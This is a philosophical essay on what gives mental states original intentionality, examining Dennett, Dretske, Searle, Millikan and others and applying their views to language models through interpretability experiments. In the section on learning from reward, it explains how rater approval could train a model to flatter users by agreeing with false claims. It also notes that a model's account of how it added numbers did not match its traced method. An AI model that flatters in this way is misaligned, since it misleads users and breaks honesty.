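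The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these attributions as purely instrumental, in that they help us predict behaviour but don't describe intrinsic properties. Dennett also argues, about natural selection, that a purely physical description would miss a real pattern that lets us predict what will happen and what would have happened in other circumstances. This argument counts against reading him as saying that beliefs are a convenient fiction, which the instrumental description may suggest.

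Dennett denies that there is always a further fact about exactly what a state means. Suppose the members of a tribe use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas that they sometimes meet in their marshes, and that this gas has always been methane. We show them acetylene, and they call it "glug" too. They are wrong if the word means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, a family that includes both gases. Since they know no chemistry, nothing they have done or would do favours either meaning. Dennett thinks there is no correct answer for them or us to find.

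Dennett says the same about states that evolved. Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only things that looked like this were other animals facing the viewer. So the circuit might represent symmetry, or that something is watching, or that a predator, rival or mate is near. We can ask which description best explains why the circuit is useful, but if several do so equally well, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which is right.

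Many people find this hard to believe about their own thoughts. Kripke illustrated why with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same answers as "plus" for small numbers but always gives 5 for larger ones. You may never have added numbers large enough to show which of the two you mean, but you seem to know directly that you mean plus. Kripke was sympathetic to the idea that lacking such direct access would be "bizarre". Dennett thinks we should give up this confidence, because what a state means can change, as Q's did, without any change inside the system.

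His examples show that meaning can be unsettled in borderline cases, but not that it is unsettled everywhere, since "glug" clearly doesn't mean bananas. His test for belief may also be too easy to pass. We could predict what Block's look-up machine would type by attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it, even though it only finds stored replies.

One can also accept part of Dennett's view and still distinguish minds from written words. Amir Horowitz argues that mental states can have original intentionality without having intrinsic intentionality. He thinks we interpret our own states without noticing, because we do it from the inside. Our practices of interpretation, in his view, can still give the meaning of thoughts priority over the meaning of words. The walker's card would then borrow its meaning from her thought, even though the thought's meaning isn't intrinsic either. But this account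 doesn't clearly exclude the robot, which also has something like opinions about what its own states mean.

### Does learning or selection make the difference?

Dretske wrote to Dennett that one could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. The robot might acquire it by learning. As it learned where to find energy, its states would gain functions that nobody had assigned to them. A robot with centuries of experience would then have original intentionality as we do, so Dretske's distinction doesn't separate people from machines.

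Dretske's account separates what we learn from what we are born with. Dretske accepted this, and told Dennett that he didn't think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest before it has had a chance to learn anything. Dretske would say it has no reason of its own for doing this, and it probably has no idea what the behaviour achieves. Dennett agrees that the cuckoo is very different from a murderer who knows exactly what he is doing, but he thinks there are many cases in between and no sharp boundary.

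He also argues that if trial and error during an animal's life can give its states meaning, trial and error over many generations should too. Dretske can reply, as he could about the scarlet gilia, that no individual's connections changed because of what its states indicated. That is a good reason to deny that the cuckoo's reasons are its own, but a weaker reason to deny that its states are about anything. Something in the cuckoo might represent an egg even if natural selection, rather than the cuckoo's own learning, explains why it pushes the egg.

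Millikan accepts selection as a source of content. As Adam Pautz summarises her view, a state's content depends on the normal conditions for the proper function of the systems that respond to it. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The systems that control its snapping are there because they fed its ancestors, and they did so only when the moving object was food. On this kind of account, the frog's state represents food, so it is wrong about the pellet, even though nobody designed the state or interprets it.

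This gives Millikan a principled way to distinguish states that selection has given a function from states like Swampman's, which arose by chance. Selection may not always determine content precisely, since the objects that fed the frog's ancestors were both food and insects. Dennett thinks such cases have no single correct answer, but he otherwise counts Millikan as an ally.

The two-bitser's function comes from the people who made or chose it, but machines could also get functions in a way much more like the frog's. Suppose a factory varies the wiring of its robots at random and copies those that keep running longest. After many generations, most of its robots have a state that comes on when their batteries are low and sends them to a charger. The state is common because it kept earlier robots running, although no engineer planned it or knows it exists. Someone built the factory, but it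 is hard to see why that should prevent the state from having the same kind of function as the frog's.

### Must meaning be felt?

Searle can answer Dennett without appealing to origins. Even if people and robots are both survival machines, people are conscious and the robots may not be. Under Searle's connection principle, an unconscious state has intrinsic intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious (Searle, 1990, *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*). Maria still believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia while she is asleep, because she could wake up and think so. Searle therefore rejects many scientists' explanations of vision, in which the brain follows rules that nobody could ever become aware of. He says there are no such mental rules, only neural mechanisms that are useful to the animal. He compares this to how Darwin's theory replaced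 explanations that credited nature with intentions.

Searle argues that an intentional state always represents things under some aspect. Wanting to see Hesperus differs from wanting to see Phosphorus, although both are Venus. He thinks these aspects are essential to a state, and that we can make sense of them only if the state could be conscious. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that potential consciousness is the only thing Searle can think of to distinguish original intentionality from a fake.

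There is at least one other candidate, a thought's role in reasoning, which Block's two-factor theory treats as part of the thought's content. Someone who wants to see Hesperus but has never heard of Phosphorus will ask different questions, and look things up under a different name, from someone who wants to see Phosphorus. These differences don't seem to depend on feeling. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, his commentary on Searle's paper, Block also doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious processes count as mental. They may not need to care to explain vision, but the question matters here because Searle uses the same principle to decide which states are really about something.

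Other philosophers give feeling an even larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a family of theories that explain intentionality by felt experience rather than by causes or functions. In a 2013 paper, Terence Horgan claimed that the "real moral" of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires states whose felt character is itself about something. Horgan and Tienson argue that when you see a red pen on a table, you experience the red as the colour of an object at a certain place in the room, and that this content is inseparable from how the experience feels. Kriegel says in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* that intentionality first appears with experiences of the right kind and can then be "passed around" to things that feel nothing.

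Some supporters also claim that felt character makes content determinate, which would supply the deeper fact that Dennett denies. But felt character doesn't determine what "glug" means, because thinking about the gas would presumably feel the same to the tribe whether the word meant methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon. Supporters could say that the felt content is only something like "that invisible stuff that explodes". That content may be quite definite, but it doesn't settle whether the tribe is wrong to call acetylene "glug".

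The pen is also a favourable example, because it clearly feels like something to see a pen. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, see too little reason to think that how a mental state feels determines even the beliefs we form through perception, and doubt that it determines any intentional states outside perception. It is hard to say what feeling would distinguish believing that the bank closes at four from believing that it closes at five.

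It also seems possible to understand something without having the right feeling, or any feeling at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You answer "12", but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If feeling determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question but somehow answered it correctly. It seems at least as natural to say that you understood the question and had a strange experience. Horgan could object that anyone with that experience would be surprised to hear herself say "12". But surprise would normally affect what she did next, and we can suppose that she carries on as if nothing were wrong.

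The real case of Daniel Tammet, a mathematical savant, is less clear. He reports that when he recites thousands of digits of pi, colours reveal the next digit to him. The encyclopedia suggests that unconscious processing may produce both the colours and the digits. If so, he can produce the digits without relying on the colours, but it doesn't follow that he could understand what pi is without being conscious at all.

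Dennett thinks Searle confuses a state's having meaning with someone's being conscious of that meaning. This criticism is fair if Searle simply assumes that the two go together, but he argues that they do, using the connection principle. The principle would draw a non-arbitrary line without excluding every machine, since Searle allows that an artefact with the right causal powers could be conscious. But it is hard to apply. If the survival robot said that it dreaded the winter, Dennett would take this as good evidence of what its states mean. Searle would first want to know whether it felt any dread, and its saying so wouldn't settle that for him.

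## Do language models meet any of these conditions?

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are short words or pieces of words. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time. Current models answer questions about burned hamburgers, and about almost anything else, far better than Schank's programs did. We can therefore apply all three arguments to existing machines.

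### A trained network in the Chinese Room

Suppose we replace the man's rule book with a neural network that he has to work through by hand. The network has 100 billion learned numbers, or parameters, most of which are connection weights. For each new token, he has to multiply nearly every weight by a signal and add the result to a running total. That takes about two steps per parameter, or 200 billion steps. At one step a second without a break, he would need about 6,300 years to produce a single token and over 300,000 years to produce a 50-token reply.

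If the man in Searle's Chinese room ran a language model by hand, his instructions would fit in a booklet, because they would consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding. Whatever is specific to Chinese would lie in the model's 100 billion numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, set those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicted text well. The AI company Anthropic explains in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that its models learn their own strategies for solving problems, and that its staff don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

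This makes little difference to Searle's main argument, which doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. He had already applied it to neural networks in his exchange with the Churchlands. The systems reply also still applies.

But learned numbers are a problem for Searle's explanation of why computers seem to understand. He thought a computer's symbols were about something only for the people who write its programs and use the results. Schank's team chose what each part of the restaurant script stood for. The engineers who train a language model don't assign meanings to the patterns of activity inside it, and have to run experiments to find out what those patterns do. If one of those patterns is about hamburgers, that isn't because an engineer labelled it that way. Searle could still say the pattern is about nothing, but he would need a reason other than that its meaning comes from an engineer's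 label.

The man's ignorance is also weaker evidence against understanding when he runs a language model by hand than it was in Searle's original story. There he handles Chinese characters, each of which means something to people outside the room. With a language model, he handles mostly numbers that mean nothing individually. Any meaning would belong to patterns spread over thousands of them, and he would be no more likely to notice it than someone who watched a brain one nerve cell at a time.

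Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, at least in domains where we can specify what counts as a correct answer. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, so a finite rule book can't list all the answers and must contain a method for calculating them. Choi then defines meaning in such a domain as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs. Syntax is enough under that definition, but Searle would reject it because he denied that a machine that calculates correctly knows what the numbers mean. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for separate treatment.

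### What separates a model from a look-up table

Choi's point about methods is more useful against the comparison with Block's look-up machine. A model's 100 billion parameters fit on an ordinary hard disk, which is far too small for Block's table. Lin (2026) likewise says in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training produces an approximation to the probability of each continuation given the preceding text, not a table of stored completions.

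Models do memorise some things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's internal activity estimates that the sum is near 92. In parallel, other activity determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like an entry in a table.

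But the model uses that entry in very different contexts. It also becomes active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In Block's machine, the sum and the citation would lie on separate branches of the tree, with no common part that an engineer could change.

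The researchers also asked the model how it had done the sum. Its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers had traced a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add in another way. So we can't find out how a model works by asking it. It is better to change something inside the model and see how its answers change.

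### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the phrase or first identified the state as Texas. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that roughly imitates the model but has more readable parts, called features, that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic. In this network, Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both routes at once.

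In another experiment, the model was writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the line began, and they influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. These are selected successes, as the team's tools gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

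*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a larger study that Anthropic published in 2026, used another method on newer models. A model's activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction that, on average over 1,000 samples of text, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They could then measure how far the activity pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged.

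Researchers gave a model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the phrase nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers exchanged that direction for another, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

| Task | Internal swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of the state containing Dallas | Texas to California | Austin | Sacramento |
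| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

On 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of the larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the spider direction contains some of the direction for "8", so that swapping spiders for ants also introduces some of the direction for "6".

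The researchers also tested whether one internal state affects many different answers, as a belief does. They replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China while it answered questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. The swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Despite the failures, the model could still have a single state for each number, since the direction the method found may not match the representation the model uses.

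This should encourage a functionalist, because the France state plays roughly the same role in the model that Aunt Bertha's fondness for small dogs plays in her, and no line in the look-up machine's list can play that role. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post from outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, but most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic's studies of its own products.

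The last row of the table is less encouraging. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model answered questions about the passage's language as if it were French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. It could also still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. If you came to believe that a letter was in French, you would not reply in fluent Spanish. So the state that controls the model's answers about the language doesn't play the full role that such a belief plays in us. According to Anthropic's summary, a model prevented from using states of this kind still conversed normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

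People also have skills that don't depend on what they can report. A typist may be unable to list the keys in order but still type fluently. A functionalist could therefore treat the Spanish state as something like a belief and the fluent Spanish as a skill. But this makes the model like us in only one respect, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that the model is organised like a human mind. For example, the study draws on theories of the brain in which signals travel back and forth between regions, whereas in the model they pass through the layers in one direction for each token.

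### Is the state about spiders?

The researchers' method defines the "spider" state as one that makes the model more likely to produce the word "spider". We could describe the experiment without mentioning animals. The researchers replaced a pattern that promotes one word with a pattern that promotes another, and the second word goes with "six" in most text people write. The model would have given the same answers whether the state was about spiders, about the word "spider", or about nothing.

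Some evidence suggests that such states are not tied to single words. Claude 3.5 Haiku can give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and Lindsey and colleagues found that 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the process were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. So the state is at least as general as what "small" and "petit" have in common. But that might be how people use them with other words, which a model could learn without its states being about size.

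In terms of Block's two-factor theory, the swaps are evidence about the state's role but not about its relation to things outside the model. To learn about that relation, we have to find out what normally causes the state.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models cannot intend to refer to things, because they have had no contact with those things except through text. Many models are no longer limited to text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the term "LLM" for models that process images and commands to other software as well as language. In one example from the 2026 study, the researchers' method picked out a face-related state while Sonnet 4.5 was processing a picture of a face. A real face can thus cause such a state through a camera, without anyone describing it in words. Searle and the externalists would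 disagree about this case for the same reasons they disagreed about the robot's camera. A state that responds only to text about spiders is harder to assess, because its connection with spiders runs through the people who wrote about them.

### Do the words need an intention behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kinds of intention, and that language models can't have such intentions. They describe a woman called Sita who mistakes a cricket bat in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners could more easily take it to mean a cricket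 bat.

On their account, the intention is just a connection between an internal representation and what someone does, and it need not be a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and she intends to talk about the animal if the first concept leads her to speak.

They deny that models have even this. A model turns text into numbers before processing it, and it gives the letters of "bat" the same numbers whether the subject is zoology or cricket. They add that when Sita gives directions from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about both places, whereas a model has no memories of either and computes only which tokens tend to go together.

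The point about "bat" is correct for the model's input but not for its later processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, while later layers add information worked out from the rest of the text. The Dallas experiment also looks rather like what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say never happens. When asked about Dallas, the model activates an internal state associated with Texas, and that state helps to produce the answer. By their definition, this would be an intention if the internal state represents Texas.

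Sceptics have grounds for doubting that a language model has intentionality. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language. But nothing in the impulses in your optic nerve marks them as signals from an eye either. If your visual states are about trees, something other than a label on the impulses must make them about trees, and the same could be true of a model's states.

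Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think that connections through other speakers can be enough for reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this view with the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Lucy had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, since the proof was Gödel's. But when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A language model also gets names from people who used them to refer to someone, so on this view it could refer in the same way.

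Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor, so a speaker must intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention has to be very slight, since many speakers could not describe it, and that nobody has shown that a model lacks it.

This dispute is about the model's words, so it may not settle whether the model has thoughts. The writing on the walker's card refers to a bridge even though the card has no intentions. But Lucy's belief about Peano also depends on other people's use of his name, and we don't conclude that she has only borrowed intentionality. So depending on a community for reference doesn't disqualify the model. Lucy also has a belief that she can use, for example in deciding what to tell her teacher, and the swap experiments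 bear on whether a model has anything similar.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we read meaning into a model's words, as we might read meaning into an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence in the sand. The comparison is unfair in one way, because the ant's sentence could be true only by luck, whereas a model's words depend systematically on what millions of people wrote. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest comparing the model to a photocopier, which intends nothing but makes copies that mean what the original meant. This comparison suits passages a model reproduces from memory better than answers nobody has written before.

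Some philosophers go further and attribute mental states to models. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to a language user soon fades with ELIZA but survives with a language model, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues report in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a model that stayed consistent might just sustain the illusion better. In a 2024 paper, Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein relied less on conversation, arguing that models satisfy conditions from several leading theories of representation. However, they found the evidence inconclusive about whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

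Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no discovery about a model's internal workings or abilities could settle the matter. On this view, to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold you to, and only the human in a conversation does this. That may well be true of assertion, but it is less convincing as a condition on having thoughts at all, since a dog can believe that there are sausages on the table without being answerable to anyone for the belief.

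### Learning from text

For Dretske, the important question is how a model's states came to control its output. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a piece of text, and the training procedure compares its prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights. If a state that correlates with spiders comes to promote "eight" before "legs" because this improves the predictions, that seems to meet Butlin's three conditions.

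But the state correlates with both spiders and text about spiders. Writers mention eight legs because spiders have them, so if spiders had six, the text would be different and so would the model. The state might therefore indicate something about spiders, as a fuel gauge indicates the petrol level through an electric current. Correlation is enough on Butlin's looser standard, but not on Dretske's strict one, which requires the probability that the text matches the world to be 1. It is less than 1 because people also write stories, tell jokes and make mistakes.

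Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument suggests that only text matters in training. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its writing had the same patterns as English writing, training on it would produce exactly the same weights. They take this to show that a model is not sensitive to what makes text intelligible, and one might conclude that its states can't be about spiders.

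That conclusion doesn't follow. A bird that learned to peck at red pellets would have the same connections if some other food had looked and tasted the same, but we don't infer from this that the bird represents only patterns on its retina. Externalists expect two systems that are alike inside to differ in content if their surroundings differ, just as the content of the states of Dennett's coin detector changes when it is moved to Panama.

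A stronger reason for thinking that the states are about text is that training rewards a model for predicting the text even when the text is wrong. Many people believe that red makes bulls angry, although bulls can hardly distinguish it from other dark colours. If most of the training text repeats this mistake, training strengthens whatever states lead the model to predict "red". On Dretske's theory, a state represents whatever explains why it gained control, which in this case is what people write about bulls rather than what bulls see.

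This doubt hardly matters for at least one kind of state. Given a passage with lines of a certain width, Claude Sonnet 4.5 can continue it and break its own lines at about the right place. To do so, it has to keep track of how many characters a line contains. A state that indicates that the line is nearly full could have gained control over line breaks because it indicated that, and it could be wrong if the line contained something unusual. Line length is a feature of the text itself, so the state can indicate it without relying on a writer's report. If Dretske is right about what makes a state a representation, models may well represent many features of text, even if it is doubtful that text alone gives them representations of spiders.

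In a 2024 paper, Jumbly Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to words instead of internal states. The word "spider" survives in English because it has helped people communicate about spiders, and that gives the word a function, which it may keep when a model produces it. On this view, a model's sentence about spiders can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model represents a spider. But that meaning would not give the model a reason of its own for producing the words.

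### Learning from reward

After training a model on text, companies usually train it further. They may show it examples of good answers, or let it produce its own and reward those that people prefer. Lin stresses that this further training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to a finished model. Companies also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program the model wrote runs correctly.

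This is much closer to the rat and the lever, because the model now produces something and what follows depends on what it produced. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that such training can give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. People tend to prefer true answers, so a state that distinguishes true answers from false ones can gain influence for that reason.

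What a model learns from human ratings depends on what the raters know. Suppose users often make a certain false claim, and a state in the model is active when they do. If 40 of 100 raters know that the claim is false and reward a correction, while 60 don't know and reward agreement, training will tend to strengthen the link between that state and agreeing. The model would then have learned to flatter. The link would still have been strengthened because of what the state indicates, so Dretske could say that the model agrees for a reason of its own, but the reason would be approval, not truth.

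Tests of computer programs don't have this problem. Suppose a model can run a program, read the error message and try again, and one of its states becomes active when the program uses an undefined name. If changes that the model makes while in this state tend to get the program working, the state will gain control over those changes because it indicates a real fault in the program, regardless of a rater's opinion. This would meet Butlin's three conditions and his further requirement that a system learn from the consequences of its actions. The model would also fit the definition that van Duijn and colleagues use, in which an agent acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt.

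To confirm that a model has such a state, we would have to follow the model through training and see why the state gained its influence, because swapping states in a finished model can show only that the state has that influence now.

One experiment in the 2026 study did change a model's training, and the result fits poorly with Dretske's account. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the situations themselves improved, although they had not trained that behaviour. States connected with words such as "honest" and "ethical" became active in those situations, and suppressing these states removed most of the improvement.

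So a state came to control the model's behaviour, although nobody had rewarded it for doing that. On Dretske's theory, it is hard to say that the model behaved honestly for its own reasons, because the results of behaving honestly played no part in producing the behaviour. But people often act on principles they first learned to recite, and we don't deny that they have reasons. Ludwig raised the same difficulty about new actions, and here it arises in a machine whose training we can control.

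### Is training more like learning or evolution?

A critic may say that all of this happens before the company releases the model. The weights are fixed by then, and Lin points out that the model does not keep learning from its conversations. In that respect it resembles the scarlet gilia, which starts life with connections that earlier events have shaped and that its own experience can't improve.

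In most other respects, training is unlike evolution. No gilia plant changed its own connections, but a model in training is usually a single network whose weights change gradually in response to its own errors. Those weights, or copies of them, later produce its answers. Training can still explain those answers after the weights stop changing, just as a bird's earlier learning would still explain its pecking if the bird stopped learning.

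As with the warehouse robots, whether the model in a particular conversation did the learning depends on whether copied learning counts as a system's own. If the learner is the set of weights, every conversation involves something with a long training history, but if the learner is the individual conversation, it starts with no past.

Even with fixed weights, earlier parts of a conversation can change what a model does later. Van Duijn and colleagues write that learning during use has a growing role alongside learning in training. In one of the 2026 experiments, a model received a record of its choices between A and B, ending with A, and a report that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. After a report of happiness, states connected with repeating became active and the model chose A again, while after a report of sadness, states connected with switching became active and it chose B.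 When the researchers swapped these states, the choices reversed.

This resembles small-scale reward learning, but the model only received a report that the outcome was good or bad, and it could already connect good outcomes with repeating a choice. A better example would be an agent that tries a command, detects that it failed and avoids it for the rest of the job. Its own action has then changed its later behaviour, and Dretske never said how long such a change must last. But unless other software saves a record of the failure, the agent starts the next job with the same weights and no information about what happened.
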